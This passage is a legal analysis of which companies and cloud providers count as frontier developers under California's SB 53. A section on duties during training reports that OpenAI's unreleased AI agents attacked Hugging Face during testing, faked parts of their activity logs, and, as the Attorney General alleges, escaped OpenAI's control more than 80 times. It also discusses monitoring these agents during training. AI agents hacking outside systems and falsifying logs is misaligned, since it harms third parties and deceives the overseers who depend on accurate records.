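In the abandoned run, the company loses its status after day 23 because "intends" is in the present tense, and the company has not used enough computing power and no longer plans to. A company that pauses a run but means to resume from a saved copy of the model still has the intention. One could also fix the intention at launch, which would make the status permanent, but the company would then have duties concerning a frontier model that never existed.

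Losing the status could still make it unclear whether the Act covers events that began during the run. Suppose a safety engineer makes a protected complaint on day 20, the company cancels the run on day 23, and it dismisses her on day 30 because of the complaint. The Act prohibits retaliation by "a frontier developer", and on day 30 the company is no longer one. A court could hold that she gained the protection when she complained. She could also rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. Incident reports raise the same problem. If the company discovers an incident on day 22, the 15-day deadline falls two weeks after the run has ended, and the safe course is to file the report anyway.

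In the extended run, the company starts training on day 1 and has performed about 6.9 × 10^25 operations by day 40, when it first intends to pass the threshold. The definition does not require a company to start training and form that intention at the same time, so the company could qualify on day 40. However, it could argue that it started training a smaller model on day 1, and that the larger model's training starts only with the additional training, on about day 46. This argument is stronger when the original run ended long ago. If a company decides a year after release to add a large amount of reinforcement learning, it has no training under way when it decides, so the start of the new training is the more natural date.

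A firm that has left the business remains a frontier developer because it still "has trained" a frontier model and "has used" the computing power. The same applies to runs that ended before the Act took effect. The Act has no procedure for giving up the status. Nelson Mullins similarly advises that a company that qualifies because of a model "remains subject to the Act's obligations for that model", even if it later uses less computing power.

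A small firm that has deleted its model would have very little left to do. If customers still run copies, the firm must report any critical safety incident it discovers. A large company that earns its revenue from other business would have more reason to complain, because it would have to keep a safety framework published, and review it every year, for a model it may no longer use. Only the Legislature can change this. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations are supposed to bring the definition closer to developers "who are themselves at the frontier", which would exclude a firm that has left the frontier.

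### Proving what a company intends

A company can form an intention only through the people who run it, so the intended size of a training run depends on the decision of whoever has the authority to set it. That might be the person who writes the configuration file at a start-up, but at a large company it is more likely to be an executive or a committee that allocates chips. An engineer's hope of training for twice as long would not count as the company's intention, nor would a chief executive's promise of a much bigger model at a conference. SB 53 contains no rule about whose intention counts, so a court would have to apply general principles about when employees' decisions are treated as the company's.

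If the people in charge order a run that will take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, they intend to use that much computing power, even if no one has calculated the total. *Legal Considerations* points out that developers can estimate the total before they start. Ignorance of it would therefore be a poor defence.

Intent is harder to judge when a plan is conditional. Every plan to train for 69 days assumes that the chips will keep working and the model will keep improving. If such assumptions ruled out intent, hardly any developer would count as intending to pass the threshold before it had done so. But a company that would consider a longer run if the early results were spectacular has not decided on one.

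A workable test of intent is what will happen if nobody makes another decision. If a run will continue to 1.2 × 10^26 operations unless someone stops it, the company intends a run of that size. If the run will end at 8 × 10^25 unless someone approves more, the company does not yet intend the longer run. A company could game this test by splitting a large run into stages and making each approval a formality. A court could still find that the company intended the full run if, for instance, the company had already paid for the chips and told its staff to prepare data for every stage.

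The best record of the intended size is probably the run's configuration. It sets the model's size, the number of tokens per step and the number of steps. In the example, 2 million steps of 10 million tokens each make 2 × 10^13 tokens, which for a model with 10^12 active parameters means 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The configuration also contains a schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Many developers gradually reduce the rate to near zero by the last planned step. If the schedule ends at step 2 million, the company probably planned to get there, even if it stopped a third of the way through. Some developers hold the rate steady until they decide to finish, so their schedules are much weaker evidence of the size they planned.

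Scaling forecasts, which engineers make from small test models, are weaker evidence. A forecast for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations shows that the company considered that size, but engineers usually compare several sizes before choosing one. Chip contracts are also ambiguous, because a company that has reserved 50,000 chips for 70 days may be planning one large model or several small ones, or may need the chips to answer customers' questions. A contract is more useful for ruling out a plan to cross the threshold. A company with the same chips for only 40 days, and no others, could not reach the threshold at the speed in the example.

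SB 53 does not require developers to keep these records or file them with the state. It only requires them to keep information they redact from published documents, for five years. The Attorney General would therefore have to demand the records, and the company might resist. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

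Federal chemicals law is a useful comparison, although it doesn't govern the meaning of SB 53. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, anyone who intends to manufacture a new chemical for commercial purposes must generally notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before starting. The company then files a second notice within 30 days after production begins. The company itself therefore tells the agency when it intends to manufacture the chemical and when it has started.

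The agency also has a procedure for testing whether an intention is real. Part of its inventory of existing chemicals is confidential, and a company may ask whether a substance is listed there only after showing a "bona fide intent" to manufacture it. The company must submit a signed statement of that intent and describe its research so far. Small quantities for research and development are exempt from the advance notice under certain conditions, a bit like the small test models that do not start a frontier run.

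Under the chemicals law, a company that merely intends to begin production must first give notice and wait for the agency to review it. Under SB 53, a developer's intention matters only once training is under way, and the developer files nothing when it starts. The state might first learn of a new frontier developer from the transparency report that accompanies its finished model. A start notice would help, but it would be less reliable for AI than for chemicals. A chemical's identity stays the same between the notice and production, whereas a developer can change the length of a run on any day and would have to keep its notice up to date.

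### Duties during the run

For established companies, the starting date of a run generally matters little, because most of the Act's duties require a finished or deployed model. A company that has already trained one frontier model is a frontier developer whatever it is doing now, so the initiation and intent clauses decide the status only of a company attempting its first frontier model. That company's position on day 10 would be as follows.

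| Duty | Day 10 of a company's first frontier run |
|---|---|
| Transparency report | Nothing due before deployment |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report them, if the unfinished model counts as a "frontier model" |
| False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Must not make them about this model, on the same condition |
| Covered employees | Must not silence or punish them for protected disclosures, and must tell them their rights |
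| Frontier AI framework, if the company is large | Must have published one and be following it |
| Summaries of risk from internal use, if the company is large | Due only if it has assessed such a risk; the usual interval, three months, is longer than the run |

The view is right about transparency reports. Even a company that sells access to an unfinished model might not have to publish one. Training had used 6.9 × 10^25 operations by day 40, so a company that released the copy saved that day as a product could argue that it had deployed a model below the threshold.

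Early coverage matters for employees. The whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, where the Act defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents by reference to "foundation models", with no computing threshold. Once a company is a frontier developer, a covered employee can report a danger from any of its foundation models, including a half-trained one, whether or not it is already a "frontier model". An employee who warns the Attorney General on day 10 needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. The company must also either display a notice of these rights at work, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send every covered employee a written notice each year.

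The starting date also matters for a company that already has revenue above $500 million when it trains its first frontier model. A retailer or bank of that size would become a large frontier developer on the day it launched the run. The Act has no grace period, so on its face the company would need a published framework by that day or risk the civil penalty. Several topics the framework must cover concern the time before release, including how the company secures unreleased weights, governs its own compliance and reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house.

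Incident reporting is less clear. If an unfinished model is not yet a frontier model, reporting an incident that involves it is voluntary, since the Act only "encouraged" reports about foundation models below the threshold. The Legislature did expect some incidents before release, and it required the state's reporting form to include whether an incident was associated with internal use. Still, few are likely on day 10. During pretraining a model normally only predicts text and cannot act on other computers, so theft of the weights is the more realistic worry. A model is more likely to break into something during reinforcement learning, when developers often let it run programs. A model whose pretraining alone takes more than 10^26 operations has already passed the threshold by then, but if reinforcement learning accounts for most of the total, as later training did for Cursor's Composer 2.5,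 the model may be able to act well before it passes.

The reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face attack because most kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released, but that did not exempt it, since OpenAI was already a frontier developer and the Act does not limit incident reports to released models.

KQED overstated an exclusion in the Act when it gave, as a further reason, that the law does not cover the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies only when a model deceives its developer in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Mission Local reports that the AI agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which was arguably deception outside a test for deception. The state would still have had to find that the deception demonstrated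 a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### OpenAI's request for monitoring during training

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted the law to apply to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It was referring to conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

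The proposal would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, because it does not require death, injury or a billion dollars of damage, and it covers the period when the attack took place. There may be many such cases, since the Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His lawsuit relies on unfair competition and nuisance laws, which have no computing threshold, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, while monitoring might catch a model before it does any.

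OpenAI already does much of what it asked California to require. It says it has expanded monitoring during evaluations and during training in which models can use tools. It monitors the full record of its Astra model's activity, including the model's written reasoning. The company said such safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this burden could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it lobbied against SB 53 and warned Newsom that early-stage companies often cannot afford to comply.

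The objection is weaker for developers above 10^26 operations than for AI companies in general. A firm that can keep 50,000 chips busy for ten weeks can probably afford to monitor its model. But it may be a young firm with a lot of investors' money and almost no revenue. Limiting the duty to large frontier developers would exempt such a firm but leave its first frontier run unmonitored.

The legislative session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, ten days after OpenAI made its request. Any later amendment like the one it requested would have to deal with the past tense in "was trained", because a duty to monitor training is useful only during training. If a model became a frontier model only at 10^26 operations, a newcomer would have no duty to monitor until day 58, and even OpenAI could treat each new model as outside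 the rule until it passed the threshold. The amendment would need to define "frontier model" to include one still in training that the developer intends to take past 10^26. Evidence of intent would then matter in every large run, including those of companies that have been frontier developers for years.

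## Corporate groups, joint projects and the revenue test

A big AI company is usually a group made up of a parent, subsidiaries that employ the staff or own the data centres, and perhaps a joint venture with an outside partner. Coverage under SB 53 depends on the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, so it matters whether such a group counts as one person or several.

### Who the "person" is

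SB 53 is in the Business and Professions Code but does not define "person". That code's general rules for reading its terms do not define the word either (California Legislature, *California Business and Professions Code*, 2009). Other California codes do. Under *Civil Code section 14*, "person" "includes a corporation as well as a natural person". The Financial Code has a longer list that includes partnerships, associations, syndicates and trusts. Each definition belongs to its own code, so a court could borrow from them but would not have to.

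Companies are persons under SB 53, as its definition of an affiliate implies, and partnerships probably are too. A corporate group probably isn't a person, because that definition treats each company in the group, including sister companies under common control, as a separate person.

Section 16 of the Business and Professions Code might still allow a court to consider several companies together. It provides that "the singular number includes the plural", so "a person who has trained" a frontier model could also mean persons who have trained one jointly. The rule does not apply when the context requires a different reading.

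Under a neighbouring rule in this code, "the present tense includes the past and future tenses". "Intends to use" could therefore cover the earlier example of the company that abandoned its run on day 23, because it once intended to pass the threshold. That company would then remain a frontier developer unless the context required otherwise.

### Affiliates and control

Outside its definition, the word "affiliate" appears in SB 53 only in the revenue test for large frontier developers. The test adds the revenue of parent and sister companies to the developer's own, whatever they sell and wherever they sell it. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue that trains a frontier model is therefore a large frontier developer if it belongs to a retailer with $3 billion. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed affiliates among the bill's definitions but left them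 out when explaining the two tiers, so someone who read only the explanation would put this laboratory in the lower tier.

The Act does not define "control". California's *Financial Code section 1470* defines "affiliate" in almost the same way, but it also points to a separate definition of control. In the Corporations Code, control generally means the power to direct a company's management and policies. The FPPC, California's political ethics agency, uses more detailed tests to decide when businesses are related. It looks for more than 50% of the voting power, a controlling ownership interest, or signs of shared management such as common funds.

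Under any of these tests, a majority owner that runs the company controls it. A shareholder with 40% of the votes and the right to appoint most of the board probably does too, but an ordinary minority investor probably does not.

### One model, two sister companies

Suppose East and West, two subsidiaries of the same parent, have 25,000 chips each and train one model together for 69 days. At every step, each company processes half of the text, and the software averages the weight changes calculated from the two halves. Each company performs 6 × 10^25 operations, so training the model takes 1.2 × 10^26 in total.

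SB 53 arguably covers neither company. The model is a frontier model, but each company has used only 6 × 10^25 operations, and neither intends to use more. The Legislature added affiliates' revenues together but not their computing power, and courts often presume that a legislature acts on purpose when it puts words in one clause and leaves them out of the next. The parent's revenue would make no difference, because only a frontier developer can be a large frontier developer.

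The argument depends on both companies running the training. More often, one company's engineers would write the configuration, launch the job on both clusters and decide when to stop it. If East's engineers did all this, East would have initiated the whole run and used West's chips, just as someone who borrows a car uses it. East's total would be 1.2 × 10^26, and it would be a frontier developer.

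That reply is weaker if the companies train the model in turn. Suppose East trains it to 6 × 10^25 operations and hands the weights to West, whose own engineers finish the training. The state could then rely on agency, the principle that what an agent does on someone's behalf and under their direction counts as that person's act. If the parent ordered the run and the subsidiaries carried it out on the parent's behalf, the parent has used all the computing power. But owning a subsidiary does not by itself make the subsidiary an agent. The state would need evidence that the parent directed this project, such as board minutes or a contract that gives the parent the finished weights.

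Courts can also disregard the separation between companies, but in California they generally do so only if the companies' ownership and interests are so closely shared that they are not really separate, and if treating them as separate would produce an unjust result. If a group's companies keep separate accounts and staff, a court might still treat them as separate even if the group split a training run between them to avoid the law. Courts also normally use this doctrine to make one company liable for another's debts, so using it to add up companies' operations would be new.

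Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic about such doctrines. They discuss a law that would regulate AI companies by their spending, and point to similar techniques in bankruptcy, labour and banking law. They expect bad-faith splitting to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier, but regulators would still need a rule against it. One of their examples is the common-control test in banking regulation, and SB 53 has a test of that kind only for revenue.

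The plural reading of "person" fits the wording better, because East and West are "persons" who have trained a frontier model and have together used enough computing power. The Legislature would still have needed to mention affiliates, because the plural reading brings in only companies that train the model together, whereas the revenue test also brings in a sister company that sells shoes. The Act's instruction to construe it liberally also supports the plural reading.

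The argument that neither company is covered therefore looks weak when one company directs the run. It looks more plausible when companies that truly operate separately train the model in turn. Few groups could benefit from it, because a company that has already trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer, and splitting a run helps only those that have not.

A group could also separate training from sales, with East training the whole model and West, which has trained nothing, selling access to it. East is a frontier developer and owes a transparency report when it makes the model available to "a third party". If West is a third party, the report is due by the time East hands over the model. If West is not, East arguably makes the model available to customers through West, and the report is due by the first sale. The group avoids the report only if a court decides both that West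 is not a third party and that West's sales do not count as East making the model available.

Casper and colleagues would avoid much of this by defining a developer as the entity that creates the model, which can include several legal entities "in formal partnership". East and West would count as one developer if they had such an agreement. The definition also covers partners that pass a half-trained model between them by publishing its weights, as long as they have a contract to do so. But it could miss sister companies, which may not need a contract because their parent can tell them what to do. A complete rule would need both this definition and a test based on control, which would cover sister companies but not unrelated partners.

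### Joint ventures and consortiums

If two unrelated companies set up a third company to train a model, the new company is the person that trains it, and all the operations count towards its total. It is harder to say whose revenue counts. Suppose the new company has no revenue, one parent has $400 million and the other has $300 million.

| Ownership | Revenue counted | Large frontier developer? |
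|---|---|---|
| First parent 60%, second 40%; only the first has control | $400 million | No |
| Equal shares; a court finds that neither parent has control | None | No |
| Equal shares; a court finds that both have control | $700 million | Yes |

The Act does not settle whether two equal owners each "control" a company that neither can direct alone. If neither counts as controlling it, two much richer companies could each own half of a frontier laboratory and keep it in the lower tier.

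Businesses might also work together without creating a company. In California, they form a partnership if they carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they did not mean to. If a partnership is a person, their operations count together. Companies that share only the cost of a model, and then use it in competing products, have a better argument that they are not partners.

A research consortium usually isn't run for profit, so the partnership rule usually would not apply. Suppose four universities each perform 3 × 10^25 operations to train the same model. If they set up a non-profit corporation to run the project, that corporation is the frontier developer. If they have only a research agreement, the university that launches and manages the run is the most likely candidate. The consortium might also count as an association, which is a person under the Financial Code but not clearly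 one under SB 53.

It is also unclear whether public universities are covered, because California courts have held that public bodies are not "persons" under the Unfair Competition Law. If courts read SB 53 the same way, the University of California could train a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. This is plausible because SB 53 provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably within that university, if the state funds the work.

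### Computers lent by volunteers

A coordinator can also train a model on computers that belong to many volunteers. Software sends part of the work to each computer over the internet, then collects and combines the results. If an ordinary volunteer's computer sustains 5 × 10^13 operations a second, passing 10^26 operations within a year would take about 63,000 such computers running day and night. Each would contribute only about 1.6 × 10^21 operations.

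Decentralised training has been possible at a much smaller scale. In May 2025, the company Nous Research began training a model called Consilience over the internet. It planned to use 40 billion parameters and about 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the full training run would require 4.8 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the threshold.

In a larger project, the coordinator would most naturally count as the frontier developer. It chooses the model's size, starts the run and directs the borrowed computers, so it has initiated the training and used the computing power. A coordinator that is a small non-profit would probably be in the lower tier.

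A project without a coordinator is harder to classify. The participants might vote on changes to the software, and no one might have the authority to stop the run. No individual participant comes close to the threshold. If "person" is read as plural, everyone's computing power can be added together to reach it, but then a teenager who lends a gaming computer overnight would count as a frontier developer. A court would have good reason to find that the context requires the singular here. The plural reading works better for participants who jointly decide to train the model than for everyone who contributes computing power. Casper and colleagues leave this problem to future standards, which they say will have to deal with crowdsourced projects.

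### The revenue threshold

The revenue test entered the bill in July 2025, at $100 million. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff said the test would avoid overburdening smaller startups, and noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in describing its own transparency framework. At that stage, the bill applied only to developers that exceeded both the computing threshold and the revenue threshold.

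The September amendments raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, a change the committee staff listed among the concessions to opponents. The amendments also made the threshold less important, because it now only separates the two tiers. Under the July proposal, a company with $300 million in revenue would have had the full set of duties and one with $50 million would have had none, but both now have the lighter set.

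The staff justified adding a revenue test by citing *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which warned against relying on computing power alone. But the report also called generic thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable", because small companies such as DeepSeek can build very influential models and size tests can catch huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids catching those huge companies, since revenue matters only once a company qualifies through its computing power, but its revenue test can still miss small companies with influential models.

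Money from investors is not revenue. A laboratory that raised $5 billion, spent much of it on a frontier training run and sold nothing would stay in the lower tier, where the Act's civil penalty does not apply, unless its affiliates had enough revenue. Ordinary accounting does treat donations as revenue, so a non-profit that received $600 million in donations might be a large frontier developer. However, the Act does not define "gross revenues", and a court could exclude gifts.

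The test also lags behind fast-growing companies because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. *Meet the Father of Claude*, a note on Anthropic by the investment firm InterCapital, reports that the company's annualised revenue grew from about $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025. (Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year.) If growth was steady in percentage terms, Anthropic's actual revenue for 2024 was about $370 million. Had SB 53 been in force in 2025, Anthropic would probably have spent that whole year in the lower tier. But the rule lets a company work out its tier at the start of each year without forecasting its sales.

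### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose whom to regulate by their spending. Their sample clause covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The clause would cover the laboratory with $5 billion from investors as soon as the laboratory planned to spend more than $1 billion on this work in the current year. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, also contains spending tests.

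Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. It beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would not have to update a spending test as often as a compute test.

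They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine a capable AI agent with a weaker model that holds dangerous biological data. They compare AI developers to banks, where poor management can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug manufacturer's actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

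Regulating the company would also make it less important to decide what counts as a new model. A developer could report on its most serious risks at regular intervals, and again before any major decision, whether or not it called the result a new model. SB 53 partly takes this approach. It selects developers by computing power, but parts of a large developer's framework cover the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a law combining the two approaches could be a sensible intermediate step.

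A spending test also has counting problems. A company may buy chips in one year, use them for three, and divide them between research and customers, so its accountants would have to decide how much of the cost belongs to AI research in each year. Companies could also split their spending, as East and West split their operations. If East and West each spent $600 million, neither would reach $1 billion. The sample clause does not mention affiliates, though a legislature could easily add them.

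Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. They concede that they have no very good answer for those companies, but they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and argue that the leading developers would still need rules of their own. *The California Report* gives the related example of DeepSeek, though mainly to object to ordinary measures of size, such as headcount, that ignore how the AI industry works. A company that found a way to train a very large model cheaply could spend less than $1 billion, but it would still become a frontier developer under SB 53 if it used more than 10^26 operations.

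## Cloud providers that rent out computing power

Few companies own enough chips for a frontier run. Many rent them from a cloud provider, a company that sells access to machines in its data centres. Suppose a start-up rents the 50,000 chips from the earlier example for 69 days. Its engineers design the model, start the training run over the internet and keep the finished weights, so the start-up is a frontier developer. But all 1.2 × 10^26 operations take place on the provider's machines, and SB 53 does not make clear whether the provider has also "used" that computing power.

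### Who uses a rented chip

When a customer rents computing power from a cloud provider to train a model, the customer is the one using it, in the ordinary sense of the word. The definition also requires more than use. A person must have "trained, or initiated the training of" the model, and a provider that only keeps the machines running has done neither. The intent clause fits a provider even less well, because it concerns computing power that someone intends to use "to train the frontier model", and a provider usually intends only to rent out its chips.

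Read literally, the definition could still cover the cloud provider, because the provider owns and powers the chips and replaces those that fail, and the definition doesn't limit use to one person at a time. Some federal guidance describes providers as using the chips. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), an exporter may need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider "will use these items to conduct training" of AI models for weapons or military intelligence.

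Other federal rules treat the customer as the one who trains. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule, contained a warning to companies about supplying computing services "to assist in training an AI model" for certain foreign firms, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, its entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The Commerce Department rescinded that rule in November 2026. Its replacement uses the term "remote end user" for a customer that takes most of a data centre's computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These rules don't govern the meaning of a California statute, but they suggest that "use" can describe either party.

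The Act's duties show, or come close to showing, that a provider that only rents out machines is not a frontier developer. A transparency report must list a model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and such a provider may know none of these. If it had revenue above $500 million, it would also need a framework for testing the abilities of a model it could not inspect. And if such rentals counted, a single one would make the provider a frontier developer permanently, because the status has no end date. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly floor, describes the bill as one for "developers of the most advanced, costly" AI systems, a description that fits poorly with a company that only rents out machines.

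### The duties SB 1047 would have created

The vetoed SB 1047 dealt with providers separately. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its April version, defined a computing cluster as a set of machines with fast links between them and a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Whenever a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator of the cluster would have had to:

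- record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details, and the internet address, date and time of each access;
- assess whether the customer intended to deploy a covered model;
- check this information every year, keep records for seven years and give them to the state on request;
- be able to shut the model down promptly in an emergency.

By June the operator had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). This question was more useful because a customer can train a model on one company's machines and deploy it on another's.

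Whether the rules applied depended on a cluster's computing capacity, so an operator could tell without knowing what the customer was doing. But the definition of a cluster could exclude some that were able to train a frontier model. The 50,000 chips in the example can train one in ten weeks, but their combined top speed is 5 × 10^19 operations a second, half the required figure. They would qualify only if their operator counted 8-bit operations.

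The April text also stated that a "developer" did not include a computing cluster or an AI infrastructure platform. SB 53 contains neither this exclusion nor the operators' duties. The stronger inference is that providers are still not developers, though one could argue from the missing exclusion that they now can be. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, and it would be strange to drop a modest record-keeping duty for providers while silently giving them all the duties of a developer. However, a vetoed bill is only indirect evidence of what a later one means.

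*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine frameworks for governing frontier AI. It finds that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose obligations "only on model developers", whereas SB 1047 also covered compute providers and auditors. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do name only developers, but a compute provider could itself be a developer if it does more than rent out machines.

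### Four kinds of cloud service

How much more varies a good deal. The table gives an example of each arrangement and the most likely result under SB 53.

| Arrangement | Example | Is the provider a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rental | Amazon EC2 | No |
| Managed training | Amazon SageMaker HyperPod, which automates part of the work | Not for automation alone; possibly if its engineers run the job |
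| Part-trained models for customers to finish | Amazon Nova Forge | Yes if its own training passes 10^26; otherwise unclear |
| Provider with its own frontier models | Google | Yes, because of its own models |

With EC2, Amazon manages the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides machines among customers. The customer manages the operating system and everything that runs on it. Amazon's standard customer agreement makes customers responsible for their own content and how they use it. Private contracts cannot change who counts as a developer under the Act, but these terms match what happens in practice, where the customer starts the training run and decides its size.

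Managed services move some of that work to the provider. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, calls a cloud product "managed" when the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance. HyperPod, for example, detects a faulty machine, replaces it and restarts the customer's job from the last saved copy of the model. The customer still supplies the training code and chooses the model's size, so the provider's role is closer to maintenance than to training.

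The answer could change if the provider's own engineers launch and supervise the job, because they have then literally "initiated the training". Under the law of agency, the customer is responsible for what they do on its behalf, but the provider may still have acted too. A sensible test is who decides the size of the run and when it stops. An engineer who starts a job from the customer's finished configuration is following instructions. But if the provider designs the model, prepares the data and chooses the stopping point, it has trained the model by any ordinary standard. It has also used its own chips and known the planned size from the start, so it meets every part of the definition.

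Whether the provider counts as a frontier developer affects its engineers' whistleblower protections. SB 53's whistleblower rules do not protect contractors, so if only the customer is a frontier developer, a provider's engineer who sees something dangerous in the training run must rely on California's general whistleblower law. If the provider is also a frontier developer, the engineer could be one of its covered employees.

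Nova Forge, which Amazon launched in December 2025, lets customers start from copies of Amazon's Nova models saved at different stages of training. Customers mix their own data with Amazon's, continue the training on Amazon's machines, and use the result through Amazon's Bedrock service. Suppose the model of such a provider took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and a customer adds 3 × 10^25, the same amounts as for Firms A and B in the earlier example. On the own-use reading, neither seems to reach 10^26. But all 1.2 × 10^26 operations took place on the provider's chips, and the provider started the model's training. The literal reading of "used" is therefore more plausible here than when a provider only rents out chips. The provider's best argument is that it never intended a run of that size, because the customer decided how much to add.

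If the provider's own stage of training had already passed 10^26, the provider would be a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a transparency report when it made the part-trained model available, because the California Legislature defined deployment to include access for "modification". The provider might invoke the exception for access whose main purpose is "developing or evaluating the frontier model", arguing that its customers are finishing the model. But that reading would let a provider sell an unfinished frontier model to hundreds of companies without publishing a transparency report. The exception more naturally covers outsiders who help the provider develop or test its own model than buyers making their own products.

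Google trains the Gemini models and also rents chips to other laboratories, including Anthropic, in which it has invested. Its own training almost certainly makes it a frontier developer, so the open question is which models its duties cover. The duty to report incidents applies to "its frontier models", which would not naturally include a model that Anthropic trains on chips rented from Google.

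The duty to publish a transparency report is less clear, because it applies when a frontier developer deploys "a new frontier model", and the Act does not say that the model must be the developer's own. Google Cloud sells access to Anthropic's Claude models, so a literal reading could require Google to publish a report on each new Claude model. The Legislature probably did not intend this, because a large developer's report must summarise risk assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, which covers only its own frontier models.

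### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows who pays for the machines, which chips they contain, how many the customer rents and for how long. It can usually measure the machines' power consumption and the traffic between them. It normally cannot see the training code, the data or the weights, because its contracts restrict access and customers can encrypt what they store. Some chips can also keep data encrypted in memory while processing it.

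A provider can calculate a ceiling on a customer's operations from the rental records alone. The start-up's 50,000 chips could perform at most about 3 × 10^26 operations in 69 days, running nonstop at their top speed of 10^15 operations a second each. Its true total is 1.2 × 10^26, because utilisation is only 40%. The ceiling is most useful for ruling customers out. Someone who rented the same chips for 20 days could not have passed 8.7 × 10^25 operations, unless they used a faster number format.

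Showing that a customer did cross the threshold is harder. High power consumption suggests that the chips were busy, but the provider can't calculate precisely from it how many operations they performed. The provider must also distinguish training from answering users' questions. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in a regular rhythm, day and night, while the work of answering questions tends to rise and fall with demand. Network traffic can also help show whether a customer is training one large model or several small ones, because chips working on separate models usually exchange little data. These are all inferences, and a customer could make them less reliable by disguising a run.

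What a provider knows about a customer's intentions depends on the service. With a bare rental, it knows the length of the reservation and may have some emails about how to arrange the machines. With a managed job, the provider's engineers have the configuration file, which is the best record of the planned size of the training run. They can also see when the main job began, and so when the initiation clause began to apply. For a bare rental, the provider can reasonably treat the first day of sustained heavy use as the start date.

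A cloud provider's records matter because a developer controls its own logs and may have a reason to delete them. The provider's copy is independent and harder for the developer to alter, but SB 53 does not require providers to keep one.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The federal government came close to collecting some of this information. On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Providers would have reported the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses, and the existence of the training run. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to report their own customers through the provider.

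The Bureau had not yet decided which models would count, but it suggested that the test might include the amount of computation used in pretraining. A provider's duty would have depended on "knowledge", which included awareness of a high probability that a customer would train such a model, so providers would not have had to inspect every job. A provider could not have avoided the duty by deliberately not learning the facts.

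The duty could also begin before training began. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* describes the department's example of a foreign corporation that proposes to train a large model on an American provider's machines and signs an agreement to do so. Signing that agreement would have been enough to trigger the duty. Under SB 53, a customer in the same position has no duties until it starts training the model.

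*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group, argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their models. This would be cheap and protect confidentiality. A dishonest customer could sign a false certification, although it would later be useful evidence of what the customer had claimed to intend.

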